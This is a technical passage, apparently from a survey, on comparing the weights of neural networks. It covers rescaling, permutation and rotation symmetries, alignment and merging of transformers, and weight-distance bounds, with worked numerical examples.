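Laurent and colleagues propose choosing the rescaled copy with the smallest sum of squared weights, leaving out biases. To see why there is only one, write each hidden neuron's factor as exp(u). A weight Wᵢⱼ from neuron j to neuron i then contributes

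Wᵢⱼ² exp(2uᵢ − 2uⱼ)

to the sum. Every such term is a convex function of the u values, meaning that it curves upward, so the sum has no separate local minima and standard optimisation software can find the lowest point. The proof of uniqueness excludes degenerate cases, such as a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, because its incoming weights could shrink forever without reaching a minimum.

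Rescaling hidden neurons minimises the sum of squared weights when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. In network A, both norms become √3 for the x1 neuron and √2 for the x2 neuron, which reduces the sum from 15 to 10. The two rescaled copies give the same result, because rescaling does not change the product of a neuron's two norms.

This method removes the rescaling symmetry but not the permutation symmetry, so the neurons still need matching. Laurent and colleagues used it for their test of weight decay, but normalised each neuron instead for their larger comparisons because solving the optimisation problem is slower.

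An advantage of the minimum-norm copy is that neurons with little influence also have small weights. For example, a neuron with an incoming norm of 1 and an outgoing norm of 0.0001 is rescaled so that both norms are 0.01. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which the function and the minimum-norm rule together determine how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Each feature then affects this similarity according to how much it contributes to the function.

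But the choice of convention still determines the layer profile. Compare network A with a half-strength version, in which the x2 neuron's output weight is 1 instead of 2:

| Convention | Hidden-layer distance | Output-layer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights have norm 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing weights have norm 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum norm | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Each rescaling convention gives identical weights to networks that are exact rescaled copies of each other. But when two networks compute different functions, the conventions place the difference in different layers, and there is no basis in the functions themselves for choosing between them. A layer-by-layer profile therefore needs to include the convention used.

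Gonon and colleagues mention the option of searching for the rescalings that bring the two networks closest together, but warn that it may be hard to compute. The result can also be meaningless if the search is allowed to rescale both networks. For example, multiplying all the hidden weights of network A and its half-strength version by 1,000, and dividing their output weights by 1,000, leaves the hidden layers identical and the output layers only 0.001 apart. Larger factors bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0, even though the two networks compute different functions.

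### The chain normalisation rule

In *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace each layer's weights with a quantity that does not depend on neuron order. They multiply the weight matrices from the first layer up to layer l to get M = Wₗ…W₂W₁, then compute MᵀM. Reordering the neurons of layer l turns M into PM, where P is a permutation matrix, and (PM)ᵀPM = MᵀPᵀPM = MᵀM. Reorderings of earlier layers cancel inside M, so the method does not require matching neurons between the networks.

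The rule only partly removes the rescaling symmetry, because MᵀM still depends on the scale of the chain's last layer unless one normalises the neurons first. For the hidden layer of network A, MᵀM has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The 9 becomes 0.09 in the copy with a = 0.1 and 900 in the copy with a = 10. If the chain includes the output layer, M is (3, 2) for all three networks, because the factors of 10 cancel.

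The rule also misses real differences. Rotating a layer's neurons among themselves leaves MᵀM unchanged but generally changes what a ReLU network computes. M also leaves out the activations. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) outputs the absolute value of x1, but its full chain gives M = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a network that always outputs zero.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into 50 tasks of four classes each. They trained 100 networks per task and a simple classifier to recognise the task from a network's weights. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. For the three layers they tested in fully connected networks, the classifier's accuracy on new networks was 62.9%, 2.4% and 2.8% with the raw weights, and 99.4%, 99.7% and 99.1% with the chains. They also used the classifier's learned features to find networks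 trained for the same task, using tasks the classifier had not seen. For the fully connected networks, the closest match was correct in at least 98% of cases.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the same task converge to similar solutions. The results show that the chains carry reliable information about the task. But a trained classifier can detect a small, consistent pattern among large differences, so high accuracy does not show that the weights are close in Euclidean distance.

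### Path metrics

Gonon and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by comparing products of weights. They multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output. Each bias also starts its own paths. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by *a* and dividing its outgoing weights by *a* leaves every product unchanged.

Network A has four paths, two through each hidden neuron, and the products of the weights along them are 3, 0, 0 and 2. The copies have the same products, since 0.3 × 10 and 30 × 0.1 are both 3. The path metric is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding products, so it is 0 between any two of these networks.

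Gonon and colleagues also prove that the path metric limits the difference in function. For networks f and g with one output, if no weight has the opposite sign to its counterpart in the other network, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ max(1, largest |xᵢ|) × path metric

for every input x. With several outputs, the left side is the sum of the absolute differences. The version of network A that ignores x2 has the products 3, 0, 0 and 0, so its path metric from network A is 2. For the input (1, 1), the two networks output 5 and 3, which is exactly the largest difference that the bound allows.

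The sign condition holds between a network and its pruned or rounded copy, but not between independently trained networks. About half the weights of two unrelated networks have opposite signs. Ito and colleagues' distances after matching imply cosines of about 0.13 to 0.36. If the weights are approximately normally distributed, roughly 38% to 46% of them would still have opposite signs. Gonon and colleagues stress that one cannot simply drop the condition, so the bound gives no direct guarantee for independently trained networks.

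Path metrics do not remove the permutation symmetry either, so the neurons have to be matched first. The swapped twin's products, listed in the same order as network A's, are 0, 2, 3 and 0, so the path metric between the two unmatched networks is 10.

The metric is also difficult to compute for deep networks because they have so many paths. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs has about a trillion. Gonon and colleagues can compute the metric exactly in two passes through the network if every product in one network is at least as large, in absolute value, as its counterpart in the other. This is always true when one network is a pruned copy of the other. For other pairs, they give upper and lower bounds. The lower bound is the difference between the two networks' total absolute products. For network A and its twin, this bound is 5 − 5 = 0, although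 the metric is 10.

Gonon and colleagues tested pruning, not the comparison of trained networks. They removed between 10% and 80% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and retrained what was left. Choosing which weights to remove by their effect on the path products gave the same accuracy as removing the smallest weights. When they rescaled the neurons at random before pruning, the path-based method still chose the same weights, but the size-based method chose different ones and its accuracy dropped sharply.

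The path metric needs no scaling convention, but it does not give a separate distance for each layer. A path's product combines weights from several layers, so a change in the product does not show which layer changed.

### Duplicate neurons

Networks with spare neurons have a further freedom that unit norms, minimum norms and path metrics don't remove. A neuron with an output weight of 2 can be replaced by two identical neurons whose output weights add up to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 1.5, without changing the network's output. Even with unit-norm incoming weights, these two pairs are 0.71 apart.

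Theiss and colleagues give an exact test for whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer are equivalent under the catalogued symmetries. Each neuron bends the network's function along the line (or, with more inputs, the plane) where its weighted sum is zero. For each such boundary, the test multiplies the output weight of every neuron that shares it by the norm of that neuron's incoming weights and bias together, then adds the results. The networks are equivalent if these totals match at every boundary and the remaining parts of the two functions, which have no bends, are the same.

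## Rotations and other exact symmetries in transformers

Transformers have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. Some of their weight matrices can be rotated or stretched by any amount without changing the function the network computes, so two transformers can be far apart in weight space even when all their neurons are correctly paired.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and small patches in an image model. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel.

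A head has four weight matrices. For a token with residual stream x, it computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between tokens x and y is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The head divides the scores by a constant, turns them into positive proportions that add up to 1, and sums the tokens' values in these proportions. The fourth matrix, W_O, maps the sum back to the residual stream.

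The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Take any invertible matrix A and replace

W_Q → A W_Q,  W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. The new product is W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K, which equals W_QᵀW_K, so every score stays the same. (Any query and key biases change in the same way as their matrices.) The values and outputs have a similar symmetry. For any invertible matrix B, replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹ leaves the product W_OW_V unchanged. As Zhao and colleagues note, each head has its own A and B.

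ReLU neurons have far less freedom than attention heads because ReLU acts on each number separately. Attention heads have no such function between queries and keys, or between values and outputs. If each query in a head has 64 numbers, the matrix A alone has 64² = 4,096 free entries.

If A is a rotation or reflection, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the same matrix multiplies the queries and the keys. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that rotations and reflections are the only choices of A that preserve the sum of squared weights for all weights. Weight decay can therefore gradually determine how far a head's matrices are stretched, but its penalty is the same for every rotation.

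### Comparing products instead of factors

Consider a head with a two-number residual stream. W_Q has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their product W_QᵀW_K has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating both matrices by an angle φ moves each of them by 2 sin(φ/2) times its norm. The table compares three rotations with two other changes:

| Change | Distance between W_Q matrices | Distance between W_K matrices | Distance between products |
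|---|---|---|---|
| Both rotated by 45° | 2.42 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Both rotated by 90° | 4.47 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Both rotated by 180° | 6.32 | 4.47 | 0 |
| W_Q multiplied by 10, W_K divided by 10 | 28.46 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Second row of W_K set to zero | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The 90° rotation moves each matrix √2 times its norm away from the original, which is as far as an unrelated matrix would typically be. But only the last change affects the scores. Reordering the rows cannot undo the 45° rotation, because swapping the two rows of the rotated matrices moves them further from the originals.

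The remedy is to compare the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V rather than the four matrices separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats these products as the standard description of a head. Neither product skips an activation function, whereas the chain normalisation rule multiplies weight matrices that have activation functions between them. But a distance between products still counts every direction equally, including those the inputs hardly use. The products also depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which have symmetries of their own.

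### Heads, feed-forward neurons and the residual stream

A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order does not matter. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can also be split into two with the same query-key product, as long as their value-output products add up to that of the original head. This is the attention equivalent of duplicating a neuron.

The hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers can be reordered like those of any other network. Many recent models use a gated version of these layers, which multiplies activation(W_gate x) by W_up x, entry by entry, and then applies a third matrix, W_down. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that multiplying any row of W_up by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of W_down by the same number leaves the output unchanged.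 The number can be negative because W_up x does not pass through an activation.

The coordinates of the residual stream can also be changed by a rotation or reflection R. If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by Rᵀ on the right, the reading matrices undo the change because RᵀR is the identity. All layers must use the same R, since each one adds its output to what earlier layers wrote. A head's query-key product W_QᵀW_K becomes R W_QᵀW_K Rᵀ, so these products can be compared between two independently trained networks only after their residual streams have been aligned.

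### Restrictions from normalisation and position

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own trained gain. The division preserves the rotation symmetry because a rotation doesn't change the root mean square. Li and Shen note that, because of the division, multiplying the whole stream by a positive number also leaves the layers' inputs unchanged.

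RMSNorm's gains restrict which rotations are symmetries. With gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which becomes (0.71, 2.12) after a 45° rotation. Rotating first gives (0, 1.41), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged. The results differ, so this rotation is not a symmetry.

Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if no two coordinates have the same gains in every RMSNorm layer, the only allowed rotations and reflections are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. This condition held in all five published models that Sweeney checked.

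LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which rules out flipping individual signs. With all gains equal to 1, it turns both (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, −1). If flipping the second sign were a symmetry, (3, −1) would become (1, 1) instead. Reordering the coordinates and flipping all the signs together are still symmetries.

Rewriting the network restores the full set of rotations. Each gain can be multiplied into the matrix that reads the normalised stream, leaving gains of 1. For LayerNorm, the mean subtraction must also be built into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. This rewriting changes the weights but not the function, so both networks need it before the distance between them is measured.

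Rotary position embeddings restrict queries and keys differently. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A rotation of the whole head is a symmetry only if it commutes with all of these rotations. *GaugeQuant*, a 2026 paper on compressing language models, finds that the only rotations that do are separate rotations within each pair. For a head with 128-number queries, this leaves 64 free angles instead of 8,128. Each pair can also be scaled up in the queries and down in the keys. Values have no position embedding, so the value-output symmetry is unaffected.

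### Procrustes alignment

For permutations, the closest match comes from solving an assignment problem. For rotations and reflections, it comes from Procrustes alignment. Given two matrices X and Y of the same shape, we look for the orthogonal matrix O (a rotation or reflection) that minimises

‖X − OY‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (dot product of X and OY)

Only the last term depends on O. Let XYᵀ = USVᵀ be a singular value decomposition, where the diagonal matrix S has entries sᵢ. The dot product is then a sum of the sᵢ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix. These entries never exceed 1, and they all equal 1 when O = UVᵀ, so a single decomposition gives the exact optimum. The remaining squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σsᵢ.

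To align a head, we place the first network's query and key matrices side by side in X, and the second network's in Y. In the two-dimensional example, the squared norms are both 15, and the singular values are 10 and 5 for every rotated copy. The remaining squared distance is therefore 15 + 15 − 2(10 + 5) = 0.

Procrustes alignment also brings unrelated matrices closer, often by much more than matching does. For two large random square matrices with equal norms, the best rotation raises the cosine from 0 to about 0.75, which halves the distance. The effect is weaker when the matrices have many more columns than rows. For random matrices with 64 rows and 1,024 columns, a typical shape for the query and key matrices of a small head, the best rotation shortens the distance by about 11%. An aligned distance, like a matched one, therefore needs a control with random matrices of the same shape.

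### Aligning whole transformers

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) used the rotation symmetry of attention to improve the merging of trained models. Theus and colleagues combined several symmetries in one procedure. They first rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm, then find one rotation for the whole network by Procrustes alignment on all matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. Next, they pair the heads in each layer by the squared distances between their query-key and value-output products, and pair the feed-forward neurons by weight matching. These steps depend on each other, so the procedure repeats them. In a test on small image transformers, it converged after five rounds.

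An optional last stage, learned matching, adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to reduce the loss of roughly equal mixtures of the two networks on training data. Theus and colleagues measured the loss barrier between independently trained six-layer networks. The image transformers learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the language models, small versions of GPT-2, learned from a collection of books:

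| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation of the stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, only reordering the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation of the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show that reordering the stream's coordinates was not enough. Learned matching, when started from the weight-based alignment, left the pairings of heads and neurons almost unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. Without that starting point, a barrier remained even after 15 passes through the data.

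Unlike learned matching, which minimises loss, the weight-based alignment minimises distance, and it worked much less well on larger models. Li and Shen applied it to published, independently trained networks. For a standard image transformer trained on ImageNet, the barrier fell only from 6.57 to 6.50, and for the 410-million-parameter Pythia language model it rose from 4.99 to 5.65. After they learned transformations for both networks, including changes within each head, the barriers were 0.82 and 0.37.

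The symmetries inside the heads contributed to this result. Without the value-output transformations, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.17 for the image transformer and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. Leaving out the query-key transformations raised the image transformer's barrier to 0.97 but did not affect Pythia's, probably because Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which limit how its queries and keys can be transformed without changing the model's output.

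Even a thorough search over symmetries may fail to match the weights of independently trained transformers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* searched over head orders, rotations within heads, neuron orders and neuron scales, and then refined the rotation of the residual stream. The weights still did not agree, although the activations do after a rotation. The paper's explanation is that each attention or feed-forward component can produce the same outputs with several different sets of weights.

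### Grouped queries and related models

In many recent language models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention. The heads in a group must then share one rotation. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, find it by Procrustes alignment on all the group's query matrices and the shared key matrix together. They then look for the number α that minimises

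Σ ‖W_Q − αW′_Q‖² + ‖W_K − W′_K/α‖²

where the sum runs over the group's query heads and the prime marks the second model after rotation. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of degree four in α, which they solve numerically.

They tested the method on models descended from Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted one model's weights from those of a version trained to reason, then added the resulting "skill vector" to a third model, Tulu3. This raised Tulu3's average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 29.3% to 63.3% without alignment, and to 64.4% with weight-based alignment. Alignment slightly lowered the score on one benchmark. Only a small gain from alignment should be expected here, since related models largely keep their parent's coordinates. The formula allows any rotation of queries and keys, but Llama's rotary embeddings permit only rotations within pairs of coordinates. A general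 rotation would therefore change the function slightly, although the best rotation between such close relatives is probably near the identity.

### Signed permutations in RMSNorm models

Some uses of a network depend on individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a general rotation, which mixes them, is unsuitable. Sweeney shows that an ordinary matching algorithm fails in RMSNorm models because it ignores signs. The activations of a coordinate stored with the opposite sign in the second network have a correlation of −1 with those of its true partner in the first, so an algorithm that selects the highest correlations will not pair them.

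Sweeney applied known signed permutations to the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Matching coordinates by ordinary correlation recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the pairs, close to the half whose signs were unchanged. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation, then using its sign to detect flips, recovered all of them.

In another test, Sweeney scrambled a 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferred to it a LoRA adapter for classifying film reviews. The adapter's accuracy was 0.945 on the original model, 0.944 after a transfer with the correct order and signs, and 0.523 with the correct order alone, which was no better than with no adapter. If half the signs are wrong at random, the expected squared error is twice the squared norm of the adapter update, the same as the squared distance between two unrelated matrices of that norm.

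These tests used exact copies. For models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no signed permutation of the whole residual stream predicted held-out activations. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had stable partners, so aligning the models with the correct discrete symmetry still leaves most of the stream unmatched.

### Twins that drift apart under Adam

All these methods remove symmetries after training. Singh tested whether a rotation at the start of training affects where training ends, using two-layer transformers with four heads per layer that learned addition modulo 47. The networks had no biases and did not normalise queries or keys, so the rotation symmetry was exact.

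Singh copied an untrained network and multiplied each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation, which did not change the function the network computed. Singh then trained both networks for 1,500 steps on the same data in the same order. As a control, a "noise twin" started from the original weights plus disturbances of about one ten-millionth, to show how far two copies would diverge from tiny errors alone.

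The experiment compared several optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves the weights in proportion to the current gradient, or to a running sum of recent gradients. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. A variant, scalar-Adam, uses one shared estimate for all weights. The table gives the distance between the two copies' outputs on test inputs, divided by their average norm:

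| Optimiser and twin | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rotated twin | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise twin | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD, rotated twin | 0.0000003 | 0.000020 |
| Scalar-Adam, rotated twin | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |

Under Adam, the query-key products of the twins ended 56% apart on average, relative to their norms. Rotation cannot change these products, so the heads had learned different things. The products were still much closer than unrelated matrices, which would be about 141% apart, but they had also started out identical. Across six rotated pairs trained with Adam, accuracy differed by at most 0.23 percentage points.

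The noise twins are essential to the comparison. With another optimiser, Muon, the rotated twins ended 0.85 apart and the noise twins 0.87 apart, so tiny numerical errors were enough to explain the rotated twins' separation.

A smaller case shows why Adam separates the twins. Take a head with one input, two-dimensional queries and keys, and query and key weights u = v = (1, 0). Training minimises w²/2, where w = u · v. The gradient for u is wv = (1, 0), and the gradient for v is the same. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives u = v = (0.9, 0), so w = 0.81. In a twin rotated by 45°, u, v and both gradients are about (0.71, 0.71). The step shortens both vectors by a tenth, so w is again 0.81.

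Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The original again reaches (0.9, 0) and w = 0.81. In the twin, both numbers in each vector fall by 0.1, to about 0.61, so w = 0.74 and the two copies now compute different functions.

Rotating the weights generally rotates the gradient in the same way. Two networks that differ only by a rotation will therefore still do so after a training step if the optimiser's step rotates too, as it does for SGD and scalar-Adam. Adam breaks this symmetry because it squares each gradient entry separately, and the squares do not rotate with the gradient. Reordering entries or flipping their signs leaves their squared values unchanged, so Adam preserves those symmetries. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) identifies the same cause and restores the rotation symmetry exactly by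 using one gradient scale per head.

Two networks related by a symmetry compute the same function before training, but whether they still do afterwards depends on the optimiser. Even plain gradient descent does not preserve every symmetry. Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers, 10 and 0.1 in one network and 1 and 1 in another, so that their product is 1 in both. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the product is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step reduces the product to 0 in the first network but only to 0.98 in the second.

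*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) shows that SGD with momentum has conserved quantities for rotations, similar to angular momentum in physics. Singh similarly proves that gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ at its initial value. Adam generally does not conserve this matrix.

This matters for independently trained networks because the usual random initial weights have no preferred direction, so a rotated start is as likely as the original. Under Adam, the choice between them can affect the function the network learns, and no later alignment can undo the effect. Singh also trained rotated twins on text, aligned them with Procrustes and averaged their weights. Under Adam, the averaged network's loss was 0.052 higher than the twins' average loss. Under the optimisers that preserve rotations, averaging did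 not raise the loss. It also did not raise the loss under Adam when the twins had shared a short period of training before the rotation, so the increase arose only when they separated from the start.

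## What a weight distance implies about a difference in function

Suppose two networks' weights still differ after we align them as well as the known symmetries allow. For a single layer, we can calculate exactly how much that difference changes the outputs. The change depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so two equal Euclidean distances can have very different effects.

### One layer with shared inputs

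Take two layers that receive the same input x, with weights W and W′ and biases b and b′. Write D = W − W′ and δ = b − b′. Before the activation, the layers' outputs differ by Dx + δ, and the squared length of this difference is

|Dx + δ|² = |Dx|² + 2δ · Dx + |δ|²

Averaging over the inputs gives

average squared difference = trace(D S Dᵀ) + 2δ · Dm + |δ|²

Here m is the mean input, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S is the second-moment matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. For a single neuron with weight differences d₁, d₂ and so on, the first term is Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼSᵢⱼ. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) also use the fact that means and covariances determine an average squared difference, in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*.

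The square root of this average is the input-weighted layer distance. It equals the Euclidean distance for every D and δ only if m is zero and S is the identity matrix, which means the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. The table shows what happens to one neuron when S is not the identity. In the first two rows, x1 has a mean square of 100 and x2 a mean square of 1. In the last two rows, both inputs have a mean square of 1, but the average of x1x2 is 0.9.

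| Inputs | Weight difference | Euclidean distance | Average squared difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = diag(100, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 |
| S = diag(100, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Correlated | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Correlated | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Changing x1's weight by 0.1 has a squared effect on the output 100 times as large as changing x2's weight by 0.1. When the inputs are correlated, raising both weights has 19 times the squared effect of raising one and lowering the other, because the effects of opposite changes mostly cancel.

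Hidden layers of ReLU networks almost never meet the conditions for the two distances to agree, because their inputs come from earlier ReLUs and so are never negative and have positive means. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs, each the ReLU of an independent standard normal number. Each input has a mean of about 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. A difference spread equally over all 512 of a unit's weights then has about 240 times the mean squared effect on the unit's output as a difference of the same length whose entries sum to zero.

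*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves that if all inputs lie in a subspace, changing a neuron's weights perpendicular to that subspace does not affect its output for any of them. For example, the weight on a pixel that is black (zero) in every image has no effect. Plain gradient descent never changes weights in these directions, because each training example moves a neuron's incoming weights by a multiple of the input. Without weight decay, two independently trained networks therefore keep their unrelated initial values in these directions, and the difference between those values adds to the Euclidean distance however long the networks train.

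One can compute the input-weighted distance from example inputs alone, by applying both layers to them and averaging the squared differences between their outputs. Unlike the Euclidean distance, this distance does not depend on the units of the inputs.

The input-weighted distance still compares single layers rather than whole networks. For the four test inputs used earlier, S is the identity matrix and m is zero, so the input-weighted distance equals the Euclidean distance. It is √20 between the hidden layers of network A and its swapped twin, even though the two networks compute the same function.

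In deeper layers, the two networks also no longer share their inputs. If a layer receives a in one network and a′ in the other, its outputs before the activation differ by

Da + W′(a − a′) + δ

The middle term comes from differences in earlier layers. The one-layer formula therefore applies to a first layer, or when only one layer of a network is replaced, but applying it layer by layer does not give a distance between the functions of two whole networks.

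### Relative changes over many layers

*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) bounds the difference between two whole networks. Its simplest example is f(x) = abx, a two-layer network with one weight per layer and no activation. Raising a from 2 to 2.2 and b from 3 to 3.3 increases each weight by 10%, but increases the output by 21%, from 6x to 7.26x, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

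Their general theorem compares a network f that has L weight matrices Wₖ with a network f′ that has matrices Wₖ + ΔWₖ. Neither has biases, and both apply the same activation φ after every layer, including the last. The theorem has two conditions:

- For some constants α and β and all vectors x and y, α|x| ≤ |φ(x)| ≤ β|x| and α|x − y| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ β|x − y|.
- All the matrices of both networks, and all the differences ΔWₖ, have a condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) of at most κ.

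Writing rₖ for the relative distance ‖ΔWₖ‖/‖Wₖ‖ of layer k, the bound for every nonzero input x is

|f′(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)| ≤ (κ²β/α)ᴸ × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1]

Ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it does not meet the first condition with a positive α. Leaky ReLU meets it because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead. Bernstein and colleagues suggest modelling ReLU with α = β = 1/2, reasoning that it passes on half of its possible inputs.

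The proof also requires that no layer have fewer outputs than inputs, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, two single-layer networks with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and φ(t) = t have condition numbers of 1 and a relative distance of 0.1, so the theorem would limit the relative change in output to 10%. But for the input (0.01, 1), their outputs are 0.01 and 0.11. Most classifiers have at least one layer that breaks the condition, because they end with fewer outputs than hidden neurons.

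Even where the theorem holds, the factor in front of the brackets can be very large. With κ = 2, α = β and ten layers, it is 4¹⁰, or more than a million. Bernstein and colleagues drop the factor by setting κ = 1 and α = β, and assume that the remaining product limits the relative change in the gradient of the loss. They call this assumption deep relative trust, present it as a model rather than a theorem, and use it to design a training algorithm that controls the relative size of each layer's update.

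If every layer has the same relative distance r, the simplified bound on the function is (1 + r)ᴸ − 1:

| Relative distance per layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.59 | 116 |
| 1.41 (unrelated layers) | 4.8 | 6,725 | about 10¹⁹ |

Two outputs of equal length can't differ by more than twice that length, so a bound above 2 excludes nothing for such outputs. For ten layers, the bound falls below 2 only if each layer changes by less than about 12%. The bound is 6,725 at the chance distance of √2 times the norm. Shortening that distance by a fifth, about the largest reduction that Ito and colleagues achieved by matching their small networks, would still leave a bound of about 1,900. The theorem therefore gives no information about how much the functions of independently trained networks differ. A large bound doesn't show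 that they differ greatly, because it is only an upper limit.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the role of depth by training ReLU networks with 2 and 16 layers on MNIST. At ten stages of training, they moved every weight matrix along its gradient by a chosen fraction of the matrix's norm. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the relative change in the first layer's gradient grew roughly exponentially with that fraction. The 2-layer network was much less sensitive. These results support the general shape of the bound for moderate changes to a single network, but they did not compare separate training runs.

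*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives an earlier bound that covers ReLU networks. It applies only if the change in each layer has a spectral norm at most 1/L times that of the layer itself, where L is the number of layers, so the limit is 10% for ten layers. For two unrelated random layers of the same size and scale, the ratio is about 1.41, so they fail the condition at any depth. Gonon and colleagues used a path metric to extend such guarantees to networks like ResNets and U-nets, but their result requires a condition on the signs of the weights that independently trained networks do not meet.

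### Fisher-weighted distance

The bounds above use only the size of each layer's change. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that a network's response is much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, so treating all directions alike misses much of what determines the response. A Fisher-weighted distance accounts for this sensitivity across all the weights together.

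Let Δ be the difference between two networks' lists of weights. The average squared difference between their outputs is zero when Δ is zero, and it cannot be negative. Near that point it therefore has no constant or linear part, and its leading part is quadratic:

½ × average squared difference ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ

For a network with one output, the entry of G for two weights is the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to those weights. If the network outputs probabilities and we compare them by KL divergence, G is the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher-weighted distance is √(ΔᵀGΔ). For a single layer without an activation or biases, G consists of one copy of S for each neuron. This distance is then the input-weighted layer distance, and the approximation is exact.

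With more than one layer, it is accurate only for small changes. Take f(x) = abx again, with a = b = 1 and inputs with a mean square of 1. The derivatives with respect to a and b are both x, so every entry of G is 1 and the approximation is ½(Δa + Δb)²:

| New weights (a, b) | Euclidean distance | Approximation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| (1.1, 1/1.1) | 0.14 | 0.00004 | 0 |
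| (−1, −1) | 2.83 | 8 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 2.83 | 0 | 8 |

The approximation works well for the small changes in the first two rows. Unlike Euclidean distance, it correctly treats a slight rescaling as having almost no effect on the function. For the larger changes, it gives 8 for a network with exactly the same function and 0 for one with a very different function. These errors occur because it leaves out the product ΔaΔb, the interaction between the two layers. Interactions between layers also make the deep relative trust bound grow so quickly, so Fisher weighting does not solve the problem for independently trained networks.

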